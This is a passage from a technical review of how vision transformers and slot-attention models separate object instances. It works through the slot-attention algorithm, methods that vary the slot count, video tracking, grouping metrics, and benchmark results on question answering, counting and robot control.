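The best test of whether a network separates instances would remove both category and distance as cues, and *Objects as Addresses* (2026) comes closest. It compares two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras in the same photograph. For every offset, say three patches down and one to the right, the test includes equally many pairs of each kind. The score is the probability that a same-zebra pair ranks above a different-zebra pair, so 0.5 is chance. On COCO, closeness alone scored 0.79 before this matching and at chance after it.

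Here the researchers compared quantities that the network already computes, without training a probe on the pairs. The cosine similarity of two patch tokens scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight transformers. The best attention heads scored 0.62 to 0.81 when the researchers compared queries, keys or attention weights. The value vectors, which hold what a head passes on, were better at distinguishing categories than individuals. Cosine similarity can miss information that a trained quadratic probe could detect, so the tokens may still contain the grouping information despite their low scores. The researchers also chose the heads using labelled images, though they tested them on other images.

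For a patch i, the *attention address* is the average position that the patch attends to,

μ_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j,

where p_j is the position of patch j and A_ij is the attention weight, rescaled so that the weights on image patches add up to one. In the selected heads, patches of one object tend to share an address even if they look different. For DINOv2, comparing addresses separated one person's head and torso from the head of one person and the torso of another with a score of 0.935.

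Identical copies of an object get different addresses. The researchers pasted two pixel-identical zebras onto a background and moved one of them. At layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2, the address of the moved zebra's patches shifted by 4.68 patches on average, and that of the other zebra's patches by 0.98. Li and colleagues' probe on the tokens, by contrast, had merged identical cars in late layers. The models differ in size, but the two results are consistent if the tokens become more alike while some heads still direct attention by location.

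An editing experiment supports this account. The researchers isolated the part of a query that selects a region of the image, then replaced that part for a patch on person A with the corresponding part from a patch on person B. On a scale from −1 (all attention to A) to 1 (all to B), the head's score moved from −0.50 to 0.22. A control edit of equal size that left this part unchanged gave −0.49. Li and colleagues' shuffling experiment had no such control. However, instance-sensitive heads in later layers still favoured person A, so the edit changed where one head attended but did not make the network as a whole reassign the patch to B.

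The same part of the query can group patches across a whole image. Clustering patches by it gave a grouping score of 0.615, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement on the patches that belong to objects. Clustering the network's final tokens gave 0.289, and clustering by coordinates alone gave 0.325. The query-based clusters still had imperfect edges and broke up the background.

### Object identity, local coherence or both

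The models rank differently on the four kinds of test. Li and colleagues used larger versions of the networks than the others did, so the table is best read down each column.

| Model | Li and colleagues: random pairs (baseline 72.6%) | Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs (baseline 50.1%) | Adeli and colleagues: two dots (chance 50%) | *Objects as Addresses*: same category and offset (chance 0.5) |
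|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 84.2% | 91.3% | not tested | 0.75 |
| MAE | 82.9% | 99.0% | 80.7% | 0.77 |
| Trained on category labels | 76.3% | 95.5% | 70.6–72.2% | 0.61 |

DINOv2 leads clearly where the two patches often come from different kinds of object. In the second and fourth columns, where category cannot help, MAE does at least as well. Part of DINOv2's lead may come from encoding categories well, which separates a dog from a lawn but not from another dog. MAE's ranking remains uncertain, though, because its same-object signal was near chance in the October measurements.

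The grouping signal that probes read from tokens is therefore mostly local coherence, with a contribution from category. Probes can use it to tell that neighbouring patches continue one surface or contour, and that distant patches are of the same kind. In middle layers, position codes also make it possible to separate identical objects. A stronger form of instance identity, which links an object's different-looking parts and keeps copies apart, appears most clearly in a few attention heads. Even there, it only specifies where to attend in the current image. There is no evidence yet that a network keeps such an identity when an object moves between video frames.

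Local coherence also falls short of identity because belonging to the same object is transitive. If patch 1 belongs with patch 2, and patch 2 with patch 3, then patch 1 belongs with patch 3. A probe's pairwise predictions need not be transitive. On a long train, the probe may link every patch to its neighbours but not the engine to the last carriage. A further step has to group the patches into objects. If that step chains linked neighbours together, it can recover the whole train, but one wrong link between two touching trains is enough to merge them.

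## Slot attention: how a network is made to hold objects separately

Slot attention is a network component that groups patches into objects. It turns an image's patch vectors into K slots, each meant to describe one object, and can learn to do so without labels showing where the objects are. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) compare slots to the object files of Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. All slots share one format, so any slot can hold any object, and the slots have no fixed order.

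Earlier systems also aimed to represent objects separately. AIR (2016) finds objects one after another, draws a box around each, and uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether an object is present. MONet and IODINE (both 2019) treat an image as a blend of component images and encode and decode it several times to work out the components. Slot attention encodes the image once and then runs a few rounds of attention, which takes much less computation.

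### The algorithm

The input is a set of N vectors x_1, …, x_N, one for each position in the feature map of a small convolutional network. The network first adds a position code to each vector, because slot attention treats its input as an unordered set.

1. Draw K starting slots s_1, …, s_K at random from one bell-shaped distribution. Training sets its mean and spread, which all slots share.
2. Score every patch against every slot: M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D. The learned linear maps k and q produce keys from patches and queries from slots, and D is their length.
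3. Turn the scores into shares: A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where l runs over the slots.
4. Average the patches for each slot: u_j = Σ_i W_ij v(x_i), where W_ij = A_ij / Σ_n A_nj and v is a third learned linear map.
5. Update each slot from its old state and u_j. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of the old state to keep, does most of this, and a second small network adds a correction.
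6. Go back to step 2. Locatello and colleagues train with three rounds.

Step 3 is the main difference from ordinary attention. In a vision transformer, each token's weights add up to one over the tokens it draws on, so two queries can draw on the same patch without affecting each other. In slot attention, each patch's weights add up to one over the slots, so the slots compete for it. If one slot takes 0.9 of a patch, only 0.1 is left for the others. When Locatello and colleagues normalised over the patches instead, results were much worse.

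Slot attention resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Replacing the learned maps and updates with plain copying turns slot attention into a soft version of k-means. This version grouped rendered objects noticeably less well than the learned version.

The usual training signal is reconstruction. A decoder takes each slot separately and produces a picture x̂_j and a mask m_j, a map of how much that slot contributes at each pixel. The masks add up to one at every pixel, and the output is

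x̂ = Σ_j m_j ⊙ x̂_j,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and the original image.

Nothing in this signal refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the module could just as well cluster by colour or by region, and on one dataset of simple block shapes, one of five training runs cut the images into stripes. The architecture presumably pushes the slots toward objects. A slot has only 64 numbers, and the decoder draws each slot's part without using the other slots, so it is hard to draw from a slot that holds half of a red square and half of a blue circle.

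The module can also be trained with labels. A small network then predicts an object's colour, shape and position from each slot. Since the slots have no order, a matching algorithm pairs predictions with labelled objects to minimise the total error.

### Four patches and two slots

A small example shows how the rounds separate objects. Suppose k, q and v leave vectors unchanged, there is no division by √D, and each slot becomes its average u_j. Each vector has two numbers, one for red and one for blue. Patches 1 and 2 lie on a red square and both have the vector (2, 0). Patches 3 and 4 lie on a blue circle and both have the vector (0, 2). The random draw gives slot A = (0.6, 0.4) and slot B = (0.4, 0.6).

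Patch 1 scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 with slot A and 0.8 with slot B, so A's share of it is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.8) = 0.60. A's share of patch 2 is also 0.60, and its share of patches 3 and 4 is 0.40 each. These four shares sum to 2, so dividing by 2 gives weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The new slot A is therefore (1.20, 0.80), and by symmetry B is (0.80, 1.20).

| Round | A's share of each red patch | A's share of each blue patch | Slot A after the round |
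|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (1.20, 0.80) |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | (1.38, 0.62) |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | (1.64, 0.36) |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | (1.85, 0.15) |

A slot that starts with a slight lean toward red ends up holding the red patches almost completely. Locatello and colleagues saw a similar progression in trained models, where a slot often covered parts of several objects after the first round and a single object from the second round on. Running more rounds at test time than in training generally improved the grouping, especially in crowded scenes.

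### Two identical objects

The same arithmetic works for two identical red squares if the two numbers stand for "left" and "right" instead of "red" and "blue". All four patches are equally red, so if both slots also start out equally red, colour adds the same amount to both slots' scores and cancels in step 3. The position code then separates the two squares the same way colour separated the square from the circle.

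Without a position code, all four patches would be the same vector, so whatever the slots contained, they would split each patch in the same proportions. Every weight W_ij would be 1/4, and both slots would receive the average of all four patches in every round, so more rounds would not separate the squares.

The random start also matters, because two slots that began as the same vector would each take half of every patch and stay identical. A random draw practically never produces such a tie. The slots can start on the same side. If A starts at (0.7, 0.3) and B at (0.6, 0.4), both lean left, but A leans further. A's shares are 0.55 on the left and 0.45 on the right, and after one round A is (1.10, 0.90) and B is (0.90, 1.10), so B now leans right.

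Locatello and colleagues tested a trained model on a hand-picked scene of four objects, two of them identical and partly overlapping, and the model appeared to handle the copies well. Removing the position code made unsupervised grouping clearly worse but did not harm the prediction of colour, shape and material in the version trained with labels. A good score on attributes therefore does not show that a model can tell identical objects apart.

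### From rendered shapes to photographs

These experiments used scenes of rendered solids and flat shapes on plain backgrounds. Locatello and colleagues expected difficulties with complicated backgrounds and textures. A model that rebuilds a photograph pixel by pixel has to reproduce every blade of grass in a lawn, and a short vector representing the lawn does that badly.

DINOSAUR, which Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues published in 2023, changes what the slots have to rebuild. A frozen, pretrained vision transformer turns the photograph into patch tokens y_1, …, y_N. Slot attention groups the tokens, and the decoder rebuilds the tokens instead of the pixels. As Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, write it, the loss is

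(1 / (N · d)) Σ_i ‖y_i − ŷ_i‖²,

where d is the length of a token and ŷ_i is the rebuilt version. The pixels of a dog's black ear and white chest have little in common, but their tokens both carry information about dogs, so one slot can account for both.

This makes instances harder to separate, because the tokens of two dogs resemble each other too. The final layer, which many of these systems use as both input and target, may be a poor choice for separating them. Li and colleagues' probe merged identical cars in the late layers of DINOv2-Large. If the tokens there have lost their positions, the input to slot attention is close to the four identical patches. The systems mostly use other networks of the DINO family, so the problem may be smaller or larger for them.

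The decoder also affects whether slots follow instances or categories. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (Fan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture decoder, which rebuilds each slot's part separately and blends the parts with masks, separates instances better than a transformer decoder. A transformer decoder attends to all slots at once and tends to group things of the same kind.

### The number of slots is not a count

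The researcher must choose the number of slots, K, before training. With more slots than objects, a model trained on simple scenes learns to leave some slots without an object. Locatello and colleagues found that such a model usually spreads the plain background evenly over all the slots, though one of five models trained with 11 slots put the background in a single slot. In photographs and more realistic renderings, surplus slots tend to split objects, such as a person into head and shirt, or to cover the same object twice. With too few slots, several objects have to share one.

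Fan and colleagues measured both effects on rendered scenes with 12 objects on average, using pairs of pixels that lie on objects. With 3 slots, 85% of pairs from the same object stayed together, but only 41% of the pairs that the model put together belonged to the same object. With 24 slots, the figures were 58% and 88%. On COCO photographs, which average 7.7 labelled instances per image, the best fixed number of slots they tried was 6, and the grouping was clearly worse at 8.

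A fixed-K model returns K vectors for every image, regardless of how many objects the image contains. In a robotics example from *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), slot attention compresses 196 patches into seven slots. In one scene, a single slot covered 122 patches of table. Some of the others held the cube, the goal marker and the robot's arm, and the rest covered more background.

The number of slots can change after training, because all slots start from the same distribution and a user can draw more of them. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with 7 slots on scenes of up to six objects, and it still grouped objects well with 11 slots on scenes of up to ten, though the user had to know that more slots were needed. In the version trained with labels, the network also predicts whether each slot holds a real object. Adding up these predictions would give a count, but the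 network learns to make them from the labels.

### Letting the number follow the image

Fan and colleagues' method, AdaSlot, begins with more slots than any image should need and learns which to discard. A small network reads each slot and gives a probability of keeping it. The model then samples Z_j, which is 1 for a kept slot and 0 for a dropped one, in a way that still allows training by gradients. The masks of the dropped slots become zero, and the decoder rescales the others:

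m̃_j = Z_j m_j / Σ_l Z_l m_l.

Dropping a slot should remove its mask as well as its contents. When Fan and colleagues only set dropped slots to zero vectors, the decoder still assigned them part of the image, and the model ended up putting all the pixels into one group.

Reconstruction alone would favour keeping every slot, so the training loss adds a penalty of λ for each slot the model expects to keep. An extra slot therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than λ, whether or not it represents an object. A small object may not get a slot of its own, while a large one with two very different parts may get two. Fan and colleagues report both kinds of error. Their model misses small, densely packed objects, and in one photograph it gave separate slots to a girl's head, T-shirt and glove. The results also depend heavily on λ. On one dataset, a value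 of 0.1 gave good groupings, 0.01 behaved much like a fixed number of slots, and 1 merged everything.

On simple rendered scenes, the number of kept slots matched the number of objects almost perfectly, partly because the model merged the background into the nearest objects instead of giving it a slot. On more realistic renderings, the match was approximate and got worse for images with very few or very many objects. On COCO, the slot counts deviated from the labeled counts, although they followed the image better than a fixed K did.

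A different approach removes duplicates by comparing slots with a shared list of typical contents. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSlot*, keep a codebook of 512 prototype vectors, which training moves toward the slots that the model produces. After a first run of slot attention, each slot takes the index of its nearest prototype:

idx_j = argmin_k ‖s_j − e_k‖.

If several slots have the same index, the model keeps only the first. It then runs slot attention again, using the prototypes of the remaining slots as the starting slots, with input noise that decreases each round. This is meant to fix cases where a fixed number of slots split one object, such as a train, into unrelated pieces.

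The rule for duplicates is a problem for separating instances, though, because the prototypes largely correspond to categories. In Liu and colleagues' examples, separate prototypes represent trucks, umbrellas and people. If the slots of two people are both nearest to the "person" prototype, the rule would remove one of them, and the remaining slot would have to cover both people or leave one to another slot. Liu and colleagues do not report a test with repeated objects, and the prototypes might distinguish some people by size or place. But a method that treats two slots as redundant because they hold the same kind of content makes the same mistake as a presence code.

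QASA, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses no penalty on the number of slots, because they argue that such a penalty works against reconstruction. It gives each slot a quality score, defined as the part of its total attention that falls on patches where it has the largest share:

Q_j = (attention of slot j on the patches it wins) / (total attention of slot j).

Suppose a slot has a share of 0.9 on each of the ten patches it wins and 0.1 on each of twenty others. Its quality is 9 / (9 + 2) = 0.82. A diffuse slot with a share of 0.4 on each of the ten patches it wins and 0.2 on each of forty others scores 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33.

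During training, the model picks slots in order of quality score, skips those that mostly repeat what the chosen ones already cover, and stops when the chosen slots cover 80% of the patches. Only these slots have a substantial effect on the decoder. After training, the model assigns each patch to the slot with the largest share of it, without this selection, and slots with no patches drop out. A high quality score shows only that a slot is sharply concentrated, so a slot that covers exactly two adjacent dogs would score as well as one that covers exactly one.

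Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots instead of dropping them. In their method, from March 2026, the overlap between two slots with shares p_i and q_i on patch i is

Σ_i p_i q_i / Σ_i (p_i + q_i − p_i q_i).

The model merges the pair of slots with the greatest overlap by adding their attention shares and averaging their vectors, giving more weight to the slot with more attention. It repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold derived from the overlaps during training. Merging begins only once the slots have become stable. It also improves some models when applied only after training.

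Two slots that each take half of every patch on a dog have an overlap of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 on those patches. This is the largest possible value, since the shares of a patch cannot add up to more than one. If one slot takes the front half of the dog and another the back half, the overlap is 0 and they stay separate. Merging therefore repairs objects that slots share, but not objects that they divide cleanly. It could also wrongly combine the slots in the case of the four identical patches, where both would cover both squares equally. Chatzisavvas and colleagues point out other limits, including that the threshold doesn't adapt to the scene.

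The simplest approach leaves training unchanged and discards empty slots afterwards. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, remove every slot whose average attention falls below a near-zero cut-off chosen by rule of thumb. They then sort the remaining slots from top to bottom and left to right by the centre of their attention, because the next part of their system needs inputs in a consistent order. Removing slots this way depends on unused slots receiving almost no attention. If a model spreads the background over all its slots, as Locatello and colleagues observed, an unused slot may have about as much attention as one that holds a small object.

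### Keeping the same slot on the same object in video

Running slot attention separately on each frame of a video would assign objects to slots in a new random order every time. Video methods therefore start each frame from the slots of the previous one. In SAVi (2021), a learned transition step predicts the next state of each slot, and slot attention corrects the prediction using the new frame. An object's identity is the index of its slot, so if slot 3 holds the brown dog in one frame and the white dog in the next, the model has made an identity switch.

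Carrying the slots over from one frame to the next doesn't guarantee that they stay on their objects, so later methods add training signals. VideoSAUR (2023) trains the model to predict how similar each patch is to the patches of a later frame, which gives information about motion. SlotContrast (2025) rewards a slot for resembling itself in the next frame more than it resembles the other slots. With two identical dogs, the slots can do this only if they encode something besides appearance, such as position.

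*Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces one source of identity switches to step 4 of the algorithm, which divides each slot's shares by their total. Suppose slot A has a share of 0.95 on each of four patches, and slot B, whose object has just gone behind a wall, has 0.05 on each. Their totals are 3.8 and 0.2, so after the division both have a weight of 0.25 on every patch. B receives the same update as A, although it hardly matched any of the patches, and begins to take on the content of A's object.

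To fix this, they multiply each weight by the square root of the original share, without rescaling afterwards. B's weights fall to 0.25 × √0.05 = 0.06 and A's stay at 0.24, so a slot without a good match gets only a weak update.

The model also splits each slot into two vectors. A slot must follow every change in an object's appearance to reconstruct it but ignore those changes to keep a stable identity, and one vector cannot do both well. The *local state* describes the object in the current frame, and a recurrent unit updates the *identity state* using the local state as input. The training signals for identity do not flow back into the local state. To find the object in the next frame, the model adds the identity state to an estimate of the object's current appearance and position.

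Full occlusion is a harder case. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. Every patch must divide its attention among the slots, and every slot updates at every frame, so the kayaker's slot drifts to the hull. When the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents them. The decoder adds to the problem because it uses every slot in every frame, and training can adapt a hidden object's slot to help reconstruct whatever is visible.

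Their method gives each slot an activation α between 0 and 1, which a small network predicts from the slot's proposed new state s̃_t and a summary of its history. The activation controls both the update,

s_t = α s̃_t + (1 − α) s_{t−1},

and the slot's weight in the decoder, which is proportional to α. When α is close to 0, the slot keeps its old state and contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. No labels indicate which objects are visible. The value has to be very small for a long occlusion, because at α = 0.05 only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the original state remains after ten frames, while at α = 0.01 about 90% does. Nguyen and colleagues report large gains on long videos with heavy occlusion.

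This requirement conflicts with the methods that adapt the number of slots to the image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that those methods evaluate slots by what is visible, so they cannot distinguish a hidden object from an absent one. A model that discards the hidden kayaker's slot counts the visible objects correctly but loses its record of the kayaker. Keeping the slot helps most when the returning object looks different from everything else. If two identical dogs run behind a wall and come out in the opposite order, their stored states differ only in what they retain about the dogs' earlier positions, and matching by last position would assign each slot to the wrong dog.

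## How well slots work, compared with models trained on labelled objects

Researchers usually test slot models on *object discovery*, comparing the slots' masks with the true outlines of the objects. People draw these outlines for photographs, and rendering software supplies them for synthetic scenes. Most papers report one or two scores for this comparison, and neither of the usual two measures whether the model found the right number of objects.

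### What the scores measure

The *foreground adjusted Rand index* (FG-ARI) compares how the model and the true outlines group the pixels that lie on objects. Suppose there are N such pixels, and n_ij of them belong to object i and fall in the model's group j. Object i has a_i pixels in total and group j has b_j. Writing C(n, 2) for the number of pairs among n pixels,

S = Σ_ij C(n_ij, 2), A = Σ_i C(a_i, 2), B = Σ_j C(b_j, 2), E = AB / C(N, 2),

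FG-ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E).

S is the number of pairs that both the model and the outlines place in the same group, and E is the number expected by chance for groups of these sizes. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

The *mean best overlap* (mBO) goes through the M objects one at a time. For each object it takes the predicted mask with the highest intersection over union, and then it averages these values:

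mBO = (1/M) Σ_i max_j IoU(object i, mask j).

In a hypothetical street scene, a bus covers 20 patches, four people cover 5 each, and the rest is background. The table gives the scores for five possible outputs.

| Output | Groups on the objects | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object has its own exact mask | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One group covers all four people | 2 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| The bus falls into four equal pieces | 8 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
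| Every mask also takes in as much background as its object covers | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The bus falls into two halves, and two people share a group | 5 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Splitting the bus lowers FG-ARI more than merging the people does. FG-ARI is computed over pairs of pixels, so large objects dominate it. The bus accounts for 190 of the 230 pairs of patches that belong together, so getting it right outweighs getting all four people wrong. mBO weights every object equally, so merging the people lowers it much more than splitting the bus does. Masks that spill onto the road halve mBO but leave FG-ARI at 1.00, because FG-ARI excludes the background.

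The last output has the right number of groups but the wrong objects. Conversely, if a model added twenty slots to the perfect output, each holding a small piece of road, both scores would stay at 1.00. So a high score doesn't mean we can count the objects by counting the slots.

Papers often report a variant of mBO that treats all objects of one category as a single region. On this class-level score, the output that puts all four people in one group would get 1.00. When researchers report mIoU for slots, they pair each predicted mask with at most one object, so one mask cannot match four people.

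### Rendered scenes and photographs

Slot models have grouped objects almost perfectly in plain rendered scenes since at least 2020, when Locatello and colleagues reported an FG-ARI of about 0.99 for scenes of up to six solids on a grey background. Photographs are much harder. Chatzisavvas and colleagues collected mBO scores, multiplied by 100 here as is usual, for two sets of photographs and two sets of rendered scenes, MOVi-C and MOVi-E. Both rendered sets contain scanned everyday objects, and MOVi-E has more per scene.

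| Model | PASCAL VOC photographs | COCO photographs | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, rebuilding pixels | 24.6 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 24.0 |
| DINOSAUR, rebuilding patch tokens | 44.0 | 32.3 | 42.4 | not reported |
| SPOT | 48.3 | 35.0 | 47.3 | 40.1 |

SPOT is a successor to DINOSAUR that trains a second model to copy the masks of the first. Slot merging, a method from Chatzisavvas and colleagues, raised SPOT's scores on the rendered sets to 49.5 and 41.4. The original slot attention does about as badly on the rendered images of MOVi-C as on the photographs of PASCAL VOC, so texture and clutter seem to cause most of the difficulty in both. On COCO, a score of 35 means that the best mask for each object has, on average, an intersection over union of about one third.

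Scores are higher at the class level, where all objects of a category count as one region. SPOT gets 44.7 on COCO this way, almost ten points more than when each object counts separately. We would expect this gap if slots often cover several objects of the same kind, like the group of four people in the example, but larger regions may also be easier to match.

FG-ARI can lead to a very different assessment of the same models. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that merging slots doubled FG-ARI on MOVi-E, from 32.24 to 64.11, while SPOT's mBO rose by only about one point. They left FG-ARI out of their main results because it favours merging objects. FG-ARI also depends heavily on the number of slots, which is set before the model processes any image. In *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026), raising the number from 11 to 15 cut the FG-ARI of SlotContrast, the video method described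 earlier, from 69.3 to 61.8 on MOVi-C, because the spare slots split objects. The paper's training method, which holds back redundant slots, scored 74.8 with 15 slots.

### Answering questions from slots

Good masks are only useful if the slots help with something else. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 transformers to answer questions about images, such as how many small green objects were made of the same material as a purple cube. Each transformer had 2, 5 or 15 layers and received the output of one of 15 vision models. The key comparison is between DINOv2, which supplied 256 patch tokens per image, and DINOSAURv2, which groups DINOv2's tokens into 6 to 11 slots.

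With a 15-layer transformer, patch tokens and slots scored nearly the same on CLEVRTex, a set of rendered solids with varied textures (93.8% and 93.9%), and on GQA, a set of questions about photographs (51.3% and 51.1%). With only two layers, slots did better on both. Since a larger transformer could extract the same information from patch tokens, slots made that information easier to use but did not add to it. On VQA-v2, another set of questions about photographs, larger transformers overfitted, and slots scored 61.3% to patch tokens' 58.4%.

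On CLEVR, which shows plain solids, slots scored 94.3% and patch tokens 98.9%. Most of this gap came from colour. The model with slots was right 63.0% of the time when asked for an object's colour, compared with 99.7% for patch tokens, although it was right about shape 96.8% of the time. A slot can therefore keep an object's shape but lose its colour. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that DINOSAURv2's results on CLEVR varied greatly with its training settings, which probably explains the poor score.

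Models that learned their slots from the pixels of these datasets did well on plain scenes but much worse on textured ones. Slot attention fell from 92.5% on CLEVR to 55.3% on CLEVRTex. Object-discovery scores poorly predicted which slots would be useful. An improved version of slot attention had the second-best FG-ARI on CLEVRTex but answered 67.6% of questions correctly, while STEVE, a video method with poor masks, answered 86.8%.

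The transformers in this study learned to choose from a fixed list of answers, and their training data came from the same dataset as the test questions. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) used pretrained language models instead in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. They first trained a small network to convert a vision model's output into input for the language model. They then trained both together to follow instructions and tested the combined model on benchmarks without further training. Each slot model gave the language model 7 slots, while DINOv2 gave it 196 patch tokens.

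With the language model Qwen2-7B, patch tokens scored 74.9% on VQA-v2 and slot models scored 62.0% to 69.9%. A version that received random noise in place of the image scored 45.8%. Slots came close on photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds but lagged on SugarCrepe, the benchmark of altered captions, where the best slot model scored 83.2% and DINOv2 scored 88.1%. Singh and colleagues call slots competitive, given how few vectors they use.

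The same study also found no link between mask quality and accuracy in answering questions. FT-DINOSAUR, which adjusts the vision backbone as well as the slots, had an mBO of 36.1 on COCO, compared with 28.4 for DINOSAURv2. But with the smaller language model Phi-2, it answered 61.0% of VQA-v2 questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for DINOSAURv2. The rank correlation between mask quality and accuracy was −0.2, although the comparison covered only four models.

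A right answer does not show that the model drew on the right slot, so Singh and colleagues introduced a score that tests for both:

AwGA = (1/N) Σ [1 if the answer is right, else 0] × IoU(masks of the top K slots, objects the question concerns).

Here N is the number of questions, K is the number of objects a question concerns, and the top K slots are those the answer is most sensitive to. The best slot model, with Qwen2-7B, answered 71.4% of questions correctly but had an AwGA of only 15.9. A similar score that was not restricted to the top K slots was 41.3, so the answers often seem to depend on slots that do not cover the relevant objects. However, sensitivity is only a rough measure of what a model relies on. A different way of computing it gave lower scores but ranked the models similarly.

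Dev, Sahdev and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Lost in the Slots* (November 2026). They compared patch tokens and slots using five language models and found patch tokens better on almost every benchmark. They then tested whether slots did worse simply because seven vectors are too few. Raising the number of FT-DINOSAUR's slots from 7 to 64 and 144 barely changed its score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. The scores were 1,436, 1,433 and 1,453, compared with 1,661 for DINOv2's patch tokens.

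To find out where slots lose information, Dev and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced the slot vector with the average of DINOv2's patch tokens inside the mask. FT-DINOSAUR's MME score rose from 1,436 to 1,614, and a linear probe's accuracy at classifying objects rose from 49.1% to 61.2%. FT-DINOSAUR's masks were therefore reasonably good, but the step that turns the masked patches into a slot lost much of their content. The replacement made little difference for DINOSAURv2.

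### Counting questions

If slots separate objects, they should help most with counting. The studies report results separately for several kinds of counting question. The rows for Singh and colleagues cover questions such as how many cups would be left if someone removed two, which require counting and some arithmetic.

| Test | DINOv2 patch tokens | Slot models |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues: CLEVR, plain solids | 97.4% | 86.6% |
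| The same study: CLEVRTex, textured solids | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| The same study: VQA-v2 photographs | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Singh and colleagues: changed counts, Phi-2 | 37.0% | 33.8–39.1% |
| The same study: Qwen2-7B | 45.7% | 39.4–42.3% |
| Dev and colleagues: CV-Bench counting, Phi-4 | 56.1% | 43.4–46.4% |
| The same study: Vicuna-7B | 54.6% | 48.6–54.4% |
| The same study: Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 40.0–41.8% |

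The rows for Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compare only DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2. With slots from the original slot attention, counting accuracy was 86.9% on CLEVR and 36.2% on CLEVRTex. The CLEVRTex result was only slightly better than the 33.9% from the single vector of an autoencoder trained on that dataset.

Slots have a clear lead over patch tokens only on VQA-v2, and a small one for some slot models with Phi-2. In Dev and colleagues' tests, patch tokens gave better counting scores than slots in all 15 combinations of a language model with a slot model built on DINOv2, by 0.2 to 16.4 points. Seven slots can't hold nine cups separately, so the fixed number of slots may be part of the problem. Their tests with more slots don't settle this, because they report only the overall CV-Bench score, with no separate score for counting. The overall score rose from 55.5% with 7 slots to 56.9% with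 144, still below the 59.2% for patch tokens.

The language model in these tests receives a set of slot vectors, some of which may describe background or parts of objects. It has to learn which ones to count, and nothing in the tests makes it count slots. The same limitation applies to patch tokens, and the absolute scores on photographs are low for both.

### New combinations and robots

Advocates of slots expect them to help most when a model sees familiar parts in new combinations. A model with one vector per object could handle a red cube beside a green cone even if it had never seen the two together. Most early tests used new combinations of objects like this. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested new combinations of properties within one object and found that slot models generalised there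 too.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, 2026) compared slots with the patch tokens they were built from, using questions about rendered scenes with combinations absent from training. Slots did better on the harder tests, and also when the training data or the computing power for the question-answering model was limited. On easier tests, patch tokens matched and sometimes beat slots, but usually only with large, varied training data and a bigger question-answering model. These findings agree with those of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, but come from synthetic scenes, where slots separate objects better than in photographs. Slots lagged on SugarCrepe, which uses photographs. Evidence on new numbers of objects, such as Locatello and colleagues' test with up to ten, also comes mostly from rendered scenes.

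Slots can also be tested on robot control, where a robot that confuses an object with the table fails to pick it up. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* trained the same control network on 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated arm moving a cube to a target, and changed only the frozen vision model. The network also received the target's position. On placements not seen in training, the success rate was 55.0% with SPOT's slots, 32.6% with DINO's summary token, and 31.7% with a coarse grid of 16 patch tokens per camera.

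These baselines were weak. The full grid of 196 tokens per camera succeeded only 1.0% of the time, but it fit in memory only when the network used a single frame and predicted a single step, so this result is weak evidence about patch tokens. A small cube may also be hard to locate in 16 patches. The advantage of slots over the summary token is large, but it comes from one simulated task and one slot model. With exact camera settings and sharper images, the slot system reached 68.7%, close to the 71.7% of a version given the target's true 3D coordinates. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, it succeeded 5.3% of the time, mainly because the arm hid the cube from one camera and the slots kept no memory of it.

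The advantage disappeared when the baseline was stronger. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) added slots to EfficientZeroV2, an agent that learns by trial and error and plans ahead. They tested it on lifting a block and on touching a target with a robot finger while avoiding other objects. The version with slots outperformed the other slot-based agents, in some cases only slightly, but performed about the same as EfficientZeroV2 without slots. Vakhitov and colleagues say the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects is a major barrier to using their method outside simulation.

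### Teaching a network to report each object once

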